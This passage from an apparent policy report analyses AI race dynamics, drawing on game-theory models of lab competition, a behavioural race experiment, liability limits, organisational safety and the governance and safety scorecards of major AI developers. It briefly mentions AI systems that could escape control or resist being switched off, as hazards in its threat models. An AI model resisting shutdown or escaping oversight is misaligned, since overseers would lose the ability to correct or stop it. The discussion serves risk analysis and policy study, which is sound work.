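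Going from three labs to two therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while a common rule lowers it by 69. If arriving early mattered half as much to winning, with all three labs still competing, the chance would fall to 49 percent, slightly lower than if one lab were removed. If speed had no effect on who won, it would fall to 12 percent. Gan doesn't specify a policy that would reduce the advantage of arriving early, but anything that made it easier for customers to switch to a later and better model would help.

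Requiring more safety research would lead labs to race harder, which offsets part of the benefit. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. Gan likewise expects that the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, since it provides for audits but does not limit speed.

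### How much depends on the inputs

These percentages are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls his own numbers illustrative. He also chose κ so that three labs would spend half of their compute on capability research. He therefore assumed how fast the labs race and inferred from that how strong the contest must be.

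With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle for three labs falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule lowers the danger to 4 percent. The effect is smaller in percentage points but in the same direction. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but these aren't estimates for a takeoff at full speed, which he expects to be more dangerous than average.

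The assumption about safety research matters even more. If safety researchers learned nothing during the extra months, delay would only lengthen the time people were exposed to danger, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. So the case for fewer developers depends on those developers using the extra months well.

The table also assumes that adding a lab adds no danger of its own. Two labs each account for half of the total hazard, and four labs for a quarter each, so at a given speed the total stays the same. Gan makes this assumption in order to isolate the effect of competition, but a fourth lab would presumably bring another set of systems that could escape control. If each lab instead keeps the hazard it had when there were three, the hurdle becomes

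3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N) × Π/(Π + NB).

This gives 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three labs, the prize becomes a smaller part of what they all have at stake, and each lab may slow down slightly. In Gan's calculations, the total danger still rises with every lab added, from one to five, because there are more places for something to go wrong. If four labs worked at the speed that three had chosen, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 84 percent, and the four labs don't slow down enough to cancel that increase.

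More labs also means more separate judgments about what is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone, even if every developer is trying to be responsible. Suppose the true risk of releasing a system is 30 percent, and each lab makes an honest estimate that is typically wrong by about 10 points in either direction. The lowest estimate will average about 24 percent with two labs but about 15 percent with ten, which may be low enough for the lab that made it to release the system.

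A second lab can also reduce the danger in ways that Gan's model leaves out. It might discover a safety method that the first missed, notice a flaw that the first had a reason to ignore, or show that the first had misjudged its own system. These benefits probably shrink as the number of labs grows, because a tenth lab using much the same methods as the other nine is unlikely to notice something they all missed. But they are a good reason to doubt that having only one lab is best, and so is the danger of giving one developer so much power.

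### Publishing everything

Gan concludes that complete openness would slow the labs down, contrary to the earlier argument that openness leaves the leader only slightly ahead and therefore unable to stop. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier. A lab that did more research would advance its rivals as much as itself, so it couldn't improve its odds of winning. It would also take into account all the hazard it added, since its research would make every lab's systems more dangerous. In the model, both reasons for racing disappear, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them.

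The two arguments are compatible because Bostrom assumes the leading lab has a small lead to protect, while Gan assumes no lab can have a lead. Real openness is much closer to Bostrom's version, because labs publish late and keep much of their research private. A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start, so labs are still tempted to race for that advantage. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings without publishing their own.

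The model also gives every lab the same compute. If one lab had ten times as many chips as the others, publishing its findings wouldn't remove its advantage.

### Slowing down alone

A common objection to voluntary restraint is that less careful rivals take over. Gan tests this objection by holding one of three labs at a lower research share and letting the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | What its two rivals choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the same limit bound all three |
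| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down a little from their original 50 percent, so restraint by one lab does some good. But even a lab that almost stops achieves only 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab. The lab also gives up most of its chance of winning, which makes such restraint hard to sustain in a company with investors.

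When one lab slows down, its rivals don't always do the same. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of N labs encourages the others to slow only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times B. That threshold is three times B with three labs and eight times B with four. If the prize stays at three times B, a small slowdown by one of four labs gives the others a reason to speed up. More developers would then make it harder for any one lab to get the others to slow down by doing so itself.

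Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments. According to UChicago Harris, they found that if one company can convince its rivals that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, those rivals should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. This result depends heavily on the rivals believing the commitment. A lab can announce a slower pace while continuing to train a model in private, and its rivals have no way to check.

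### When rivals restrain each other

Fear of disaster can also make competitors cautious. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier", and other heads of AI companies soon supported him. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would do this without a government forcing them to.

Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are below the threshold, but when either's is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

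The result depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous a race would be if it started from the safety threshold.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, they may settle into either racing or pacing.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and permanent racing can't, because even a firm whose rival never slows down does better by pausing for a while.

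If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of that speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at much lower levels of danger because a firm that keeps to the safe pace gives up less growth.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader considers slowing to the safe pace until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both firms are better off. If the rival races regardless, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing from the start, a small loss but enough to make a profit-maximising firm refuse to slow down.

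Firms can sustain the better outcome if each keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other breaks away. This works only if they can see each other's progress. A delay between building a model and releasing it lets a firm build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, if the danger never rises above the upper cutoff, the firms can keep to a safe pace only when the delay is short enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy, which would make such an agreement harder to reach once a race was under way.

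This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't react to each other, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other continuously and can punish a rival that breaks away. Real labs react to each other every few weeks, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide on this point, provided the labs can tell what their rivals have built but not yet released.

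The model has only two firms, so it doesn't directly show what happens with five. But each firm would have more rivals to watch, and any one of them could end the arrangement, so agreement would presumably be harder. The firms also count only their own lost profits, so a disaster that would ruin millions of other people but cost the companies little would leave them in the range where racing is the only stable outcome.

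### Waiting for someone else to go first

A race can also have too few entrants. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that have each finished a new AI system and must decide when to release it. In the first of two periods, a firm can either release its system, which shows everyone whether it is safe, or test it privately, which is less reliable. The firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market. The two systems use similar methods, so if one is flawed, the other is more likely to be flawed too.

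The similarity has two opposite effects. It makes an early release more tempting, because if a firm's own system is safe then its rival's probably is too, and being first is worth more against a rival that will enter the market. But it also makes waiting more attractive, because a firm can learn from its rival's mistakes. Suppose a firm that releases early loses 10 on average, before counting the value of what the release reveals, which is 8 to each of the two firms. The combined benefit of 16 would exceed the loss, but the firm that releases would lose 10 and gain only 8, so each firm waits for the other to go first.

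Choi and colleagues find that as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the market moves from a race to the bottom, to a range in which too few firms release early, and then to a point where no firm would release early anyway. They also find cases where racing and waiting are both stable, and each firm releases early mainly because it fears missing out if the other does. More competition therefore does not guarantee either haste or caution.

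Something like this may have happened with chatbots. Google learned from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that the public would tolerate a system that made mistakes, while OpenAI took the reputational risk. But the model assumes that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system. That assumption fails if the system's weights are public or if the system can resist being switched off. In those cases, a firm could learn from its rival's failure too late for either firm to benefit.

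### An experiment on falling behind

All of these models assume that people respond to incentives in a calculated way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how 338 people recruited online actually behaved. Each played a company competing with one other player to develop a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe opponent compared with 1 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

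Playing Unsafe also created a risk of losing everything. For a player who won or tied after playing Unsafe in every round, the chance of this setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The chance was proportionally lower for winning or tied players who had played Unsafe in fewer rounds.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Participants played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and a separate test of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict who would play Unsafe.

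The rules of the game may explain why the higher risk deterred so few people. If both players choose Safe in all nine rounds, they tie and each gets 9 + 50 = 59 points. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the chance of a setback is only 90/9 = 10 percent, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × (8 + 2.4 + 100), or about 99 points, well above the 59 from a tie.

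Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions made after the first round. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. When neither player was ahead and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often than others in later rounds.

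The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title implies. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead cut a participant's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out each person's first move. But when a participant had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply that a bigger lead slightly increased the odds of playing Unsafe again.

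The researchers found these patterns after their predictions failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. Every race had two players, so the experiment doesn't test whether players would behave worse with more competitors. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a real AI disaster would also hurt the careful developer. The experiment does suggest that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to the next, and that a heavier penalty may change little as long as a narrow win is worth so much.

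### What a leader would do with a large lead

The most common argument for having fewer developers is that one of them could then be far enough ahead to stop and make its system safe. Armstrong and colleagues' model contains an exact version of it. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is

s = Δ/e,

where Δ is its lead over the team in second place. With enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 gives the leader a safety level of one half. If its lead is at least as large as e, it takes every precaution.

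The average lead in the model is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range of capability with two teams and a sixth with five. Merging teams therefore makes the winner more likely to have a large lead, and so safer. The same reasoning supports merging American labs into a national project, which might be months ahead of China instead of weeks ahead of a domestic rival. Anthropic's current safety policy also ties caution to having a lead, since the company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant one.

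A leader may, however, prefer to use its lead for something other than safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader has no other use for it, because the best team is certain to win and gains nothing by winning earlier or by a wider margin. Real companies do gain from a wider margin. By Gan's formula, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. If it paused for six months while they continued, its chance would fall to 44 percent. The more its managers doubted that the danger was real, the less likely they would be to accept that 11-point loss for extra safety.

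Fudenberg and Koh show how the same leader might either pause or keep racing. If safety research is only slightly behind, the leader pauses and lets its rival catch up, because the wait is short and both can then continue at a safe pace. If safety research is far behind, a pause would sacrifice too much growth, so the leader races on to keep its lead despite the risk of disaster. The leader is therefore least willing to pause when its system is furthest ahead of safety research. A pause also wouldn't remove the danger immediately, since existing systems would remain risky until safety research caught up.

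If the best model also speeds up work on the next one, each month of lead may be more valuable than the month before, which gives the leader a reason to use its lead to go faster. A government with a large lead might instead use it for military advantage.

Even a leading lab that intended to pause might not know that its lead was long enough. Labs can compare released models, but they can only guess what their rivals are still testing. A lab that is a year ahead may cautiously estimate its lead at two months, and would then take less care with its own system. Outside inspectors who could confirm each lab's progress would help, as they would in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although a lab in second place might take more risks if it learned how close it was to the leader.

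## Whether a larger or older firm has stronger reasons to be careful

Two companies with the same rivals and the same lead may still take different amounts of care. People often expect a large established firm to be more careful than a young lab because it has more money that a court could seize, other products to protect and long experience of running complicated operations. The contrast was greater when the labs were small. Anthropic, for example, went public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

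### A firm can't lose more than it owns

In 1986 Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the judgment-proof problem. A court can order a company to pay for all the harm it causes, but a company without enough money goes bankrupt, and its victims share whatever is left. The owners lose only their shares, so they have no financial reason to prevent the part of a harm that exceeds what the company is worth.

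Suppose a precaution costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. A firm that would have to pay for the harm compares the cost with

expected saving = (2% − 1%) × the smaller of the harm and the firm's value.

A firm worth $2 trillion could pay the whole $50 billion, so the precaution would save it $500 million on average, and it would buy it. A firm worth $20 billion can lose only $20 billion, so the precaution would save it $200 million on average, which is too little to justify buying it. With these numbers, any firm worth less than $30 billion would skip a precaution that benefits everyone else by more than it costs.

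The result also depends on the legal rule. The example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court accepts the $300 million precaution as reasonable care, a firm that buys it owes nothing even if the harm happens. The precaution then saves the smaller firm an expected $400 million (2 percent of $20 billion), so the firm buys it after all. For this reason, Shavell concluded that limited assets are less of a problem under negligence. But the court has to know what reasonable care is, and nobody has settled that for frontier models.

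A large firm can also limit its liability to that of a small one by putting a dangerous activity into a separate company with few assets, because courts usually don't make the parent pay that company's debts. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that firms' efforts to escape liability for slow-acting hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. Google would find it harder to shield itself this way from liability for a frontier model, because its own managers and computers would be involved at every step.

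A company's market value overstates what its victims could collect. Most of Anthropic's value comes from expected future profits, and a disaster would wipe out many of those profits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post about the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) counts about $131 billion in hand and roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing. If Anthropic failed, its suppliers would claim their share alongside the victims. The owners would still lose a fortune, so they have a strong reason to avoid ruin, even though little of that fortune would reach the victims.

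No company is large enough to bear the full cost of the worst disasters. Suppose a disaster would cost $20 trillion, and a long delay for testing, at a cost of $100 billion, would cut its chance from 2 percent to 1 percent. The delay would save the world an expected $200 billion. But a firm can lose no more than its own value, so the delay would save a firm worth $2 trillion only $20 billion, and Apple, worth $5.1 trillion, only $51 billion. Neither would choose to wait. The larger firm still spends more on safety than the smaller one, but both spend far too little.

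*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes the same point about AI companies and adds that a large enough harm could also exceed what insurers can cover. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. One solution would be to make developers pay for creating a danger before it causes harm, while they still have the money. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic, alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Courts normally award damages for injuries that have already happened, so the groups may struggle to win.

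### What customers and regulators can see

Fear of losing customers can make a company careful even when it expects no lawsuit. Askell and colleagues say this requires the company to know how safe its product is and customers to be able to find out, either before they buy or from accidents afterwards. Customers must also care enough about safety to pay more for it or to leave. Finally, the company must expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time.

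Drug companies gain a lot from being first to market, yet they don't generally compete by skipping trials. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers penalize unsafe drugs heavily enough. They doubt that AI companies face equally strong incentives. Customers can't inspect a neural network, just as passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software, and the developer may be overconfident about it too. Many of the people harmed may not be customers, like a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes.

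The risk of a rare disaster is especially hard for customers to judge. Suppose a careless developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster each year and a careful one has a 1 percent chance. After ten years, the careless developer has an 82 percent chance of a clean record, and the careful one has a 90 percent chance. Customers comparing their records would usually see no difference.

A firm with other businesses has more to lose because damage from its AI can spread to them, which is partly why Google held back its chatbot. Governments can also base fines on the whole company's revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue for companies that break its rules on general-purpose models. If revenue continued at the rate of each company's latest quarter, the maximum would be about $15 billion for Alphabet and $2 billion for Anthropic. Alphabet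 could be fined over seven times as much for the same offence, mostly because of revenue from its other businesses.

But Anthropic has a larger fraction of its business at stake. It earns most of its revenue from customers' use of its models, and its five largest customers provide about a quarter of the total, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Those five can afford experts to question Anthropic about safety, and losing one of them would noticeably reduce its revenue. A company that considers only expected profit should respond to the amount of money at risk, but managers who fear losing the whole company will respond more to the fraction of the business at risk.

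Large firms can also absorb penalties that would ruin a start-up. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The maximum is about an eighth of what Meta planned to spend on buildings and equipment that year.

A valuable reputation can even give a company a reason to hide problems. Volkswagen was one of the world's largest and best-known carmakers when it sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Its managers had plenty to lose, but they evidently expected not to be caught. Investigators exposed the fraud in 2015, and it cost the company over €30 billion.

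An older firm may care more about its reputation because it expects to be in business for decades. That reason could disappear near the end of a race. Askell and colleagues argue that a developer that makes a sudden leap in AI might gain such an advantage that it no longer needs its customers' goodwill, and courts might be unable to enforce a judgment against it.

### What experience does to an organisation

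Experience might make a large firm careful even when calculating its possible losses would not. Sociologists who study accidents disagree about whether experience has this effect. Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them, because their parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee and one failure causes others before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a control panel light suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the flow of emergency cooling, which made the accident worse.

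Perrow warned that extra safety devices can add to the danger, since they are more parts that can interact with the rest. A company can therefore spend heavily on safety and still have an accident. Thousands of AI agents that exchange messages and act within seconds could be the kind of system Perrow described. A chatbot that helps one person write a letter is not, because someone can read the letter before sending it.

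Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. The gas wasn't supposed to damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The shuttle came home safely, so engineers analysed the damage, decided the rings had a margin of safety and approved more flights. They later accepted worse damage in much the same way. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to a departure from the design because nothing terrible has come of it.

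On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold weather forecast for the next morning. They feared that the rubber rings in the booster joints would seal too slowly in the cold, and no earlier launch had taken place below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then reversed the advice over the engineers' objections, and the officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

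Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules for accepting risk, which makes the case more worrying than if they had broken them. NASA was 27 years old and had many experts, and its run of successful flights made the engineers' warning less convincing. Seventeen years later it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after repeatedly accepting foam damage that the design also didn't allow for. An AI company could make the same mistake by releasing several models with a known flaw and treating the lack of a disaster as evidence that the flaw is harmless.

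Warnings also get lost in big organisations. If each manager passes on a warning intact four times out of five, 41 percent of warnings will get through four layers of management and 64 percent will get through two. A small lab has an advantage here, although its employees may find it harder to contradict a founder they see every day.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. From the mid-1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which had far fewer accidents than expected for such dangerous work. The staff trained constantly, reported their own mistakes and checked each other's work. In an emergency, whoever knew most took charge, regardless of rank, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing on a carrier. These "high-reliability organisations" were large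 and old, so size and age don't rule out safety.

Some of their methods cost money. If three reviewers work independently and each catches 70 percent of serious flaws, together they miss fewer than 3 percent, and a rich company can more easily pay for all three. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near-accidents and thought the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. One of his reasons was that backups are seldom independent, because people relax when they know someone else is checking.

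Aircraft carriers are also easier to learn from than frontier models. Their crews repeat similar operations thousands of times with equipment that engineers understand, while an AI developer replaces its main model every few months and can't fully explain how any of them works. The habits the Berkeley group described depend mostly on whether managers welcome bad news and let junior staff stop the work, so a company doesn't acquire them just by getting bigger or older.

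### Who elects the directors

Managers who want to delay a profitable model need directors who will support them, and managers who refuse to delay one need directors who can overrule them. The people who elect the directors therefore have a lot of influence over safety. Alphabet and Meta give their founders shares with ten votes each, while most other shares carry one vote or none. If ordinary shares have one vote, someone who owns a fraction x of the company has

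share of votes = 10x / (10x + 1 − x),

which passes one half when x is one-eleventh, or about 9 percent. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 percent of Meta and has about 60 percent of the votes.

| Company | Who elects the directors | What they gain if the company's value rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have most of the votes | Their own shares rise |
| Meta | Zuckerberg has most of the votes | His own shares rise |
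| Anthropic | A trust elects four of the seven; the founders have 50.1% of the votes for the other three | Trustees gain nothing; each founder's shares were worth about $24 billion after the first day of trading |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation appoints them all | The foundation owns 26% |

A founder with most of the votes can ignore investors who want more care as well as those who want quick profits. Meta for years resisted shareholders who tried to raise child safety at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a legal structure with more independence, and Google turned them down in 2021, according to press reports.

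Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. This form lets directors put safety before profit but doesn't make them answer to the public, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company therefore gave a trust of the same name a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company.

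The seven founders control the other special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. They own about 9 percent of the company, judging by the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so ordinary shares with ten votes each would have given them about the same voting power. But the special share keeps its votes even if they sell or give away their ordinary shares. They have pledged 80 percent of their wealth in the company to charity, and can do so without losing control.

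It is unclear whether the trust could stop a dangerous release. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to rely on the directors it elects. The law professor Kevin Frazier, quoted in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), has seen no explicit rule that the board decides whether to release a model, and he notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust has less power against the people who run the company than against outside investors.

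OpenAI's foundation has broader formal powers. It can remove every director of the business, and under an agreement with California's attorney general, its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The foundation also owns 26 percent of the company, which was worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation given in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026). A pause that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the foundation about $22 billion.

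A later review attributed Sam Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about safety, so the episode doesn't show what a board would do about a dangerous model. But the staff's threat to leave showed how hard it is for a board to use its power to remove a chief executive.

### What the share offerings change

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 with Elon Musk still in control. Anthropic's offering in November raised $81.3 billion, the most of any so far. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork in June, but said then that some things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company. It later put off its offering until 2027. Altman said at the time that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

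All of Anthropic's ordinary shares together carry 49.9 percent of the general vote and none of the votes for the trust's four directors, so public investors didn't gain control of the company. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that it may make decisions that hurt its financial performance. Someone who bought shares after reading that warning would find it hard to complain if Anthropic delayed a model to test it.

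Listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue a company's directors. Under Delaware law, shareholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation must own 2 percent of its shares to sue its directors for failing to balance profit with the public interest. In a listed company they need only $2 million worth, or about 21,000 Anthropic shares at the first day's closing price. A group that cares about safety could raise that much. But such a suit would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved that decision.

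A listed company also has to be more careful about what it promises, because investors can sue over false statements. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz found a weaker promise in the prospectus, which he thinks commits Anthropic to slowing down only if the rest of the industry does.

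The new money could fund a pause, but not a very long one. Anthropic expected to keep about $79 billion from the sale, which would bring its funds to roughly $210 billion, or about a quarter of its computing commitments. The sale also made thousands of employees millionaires, at least on paper, so if the trustees halted a profitable model, they would reduce the wealth of the people whose cooperation they needed.

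### Size and control

Size matters most for harms that a large company could pay for and a small one couldn't. For those harms, liability gives Google and Anthropic a stronger reason to be careful than it gives a start-up worth $1 billion, but it no longer gives Google a much stronger reason than Anthropic. How much a company's reputation motivates it to be careful depends more on what else it sells and whether anyone can detect its mistakes. Good safety habits depend on how managers treat bad news, and a company of any size can lack them.

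Control matters most when a harm is too large for any company to pay for. In the earlier example, a $2 trillion company that accepted the $100 billion delay would lose $80 billion after its expected savings. At Anthropic, the founders would bear about $7.5 billion of that loss through their shares, and the trustees would bear none. At OpenAI, the foundation would bear about $21 billion. None of them could justify the delay as an investment, so they would have to want it for the sake of people outside the company. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and relying on founders who hold most of the votes is the same kind of gamble.

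## What companies of each kind have done about safety

Outsiders can compare what the companies have promised, published and done about safety, and researchers have produced three scorecards that cover most of the leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take the top three places on two of them. OpenAI and Anthropic are specialised labs and Google is an established firm, and the companies ranked below them include both kinds.

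### Grades for nine companies

The broadest scorecard of companies' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's July edition covers nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for help with cyberattacks and whether employees can safely report their concerns. They also sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged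 the six areas, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

| Company | Kind | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Lab | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | Lab | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Established | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
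| Meta | Established | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Lab | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | Established | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | Lab | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Lab | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Lab | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company scored above D+ on "existential safety," which covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of systems at least as capable as people. This category matters more for general-purpose AI than any other, but it counts for only a sixth of the total score.

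Anthropic's lead over Google comes more from governance than from any other area. In risk assessment, where the experts looked at tests the companies had carried out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+. None of the three had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model makes people better at causing serious harm. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model, and it said the testers finished after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

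The Future of Life Institute's grades depend heavily on documents. The institute can't check most of what companies say about themselves, and it can't judge how well they guard their models' weights, which they rarely disclose. The graded area closest to outcomes is current harms, which combines safety benchmarks with a company's record of incidents. Alibaba and Z.ai scored higher in this area than Meta, even though Meta has a published safety framework and they don't.

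The institute's own policy views also affect the scores. One indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. A company that is trying to build such a system can hardly sign. Mistral, which came last and publishes the weights of many of its models, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that Mistral had ignored repeated requests to fill in the questionnaire.

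Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't fill in the questionnaire either. The five companies that did ranked in the top five. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also earns credit and gives the experts more evidence that could raise a company's score.

### Promises to the White House

The White House agreement that IBM joined in 2023 contains eight voluntary promises on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Sixteen companies eventually signed it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they had kept these promises by the end of 2024.

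Researchers divided the companies' promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. A company earned a point for each indicator that its published documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest. The average score was 53 percent.

| Kind | Scores | Average |
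| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised labs | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Cohere 43%, Inflection 37%, Stability AI 37% | 56% |
| Large established firms | Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Apple 13% | 56% |

Palantir and Scale AI, which fit neither group well, scored 37 percent each. The paper also lists Adobe at 37 percent, but its averages for groups that include Adobe imply 50 percent. Adding Adobe would make the established firms' average 54 percent if its score is 37, or 56 percent if its score is 50.

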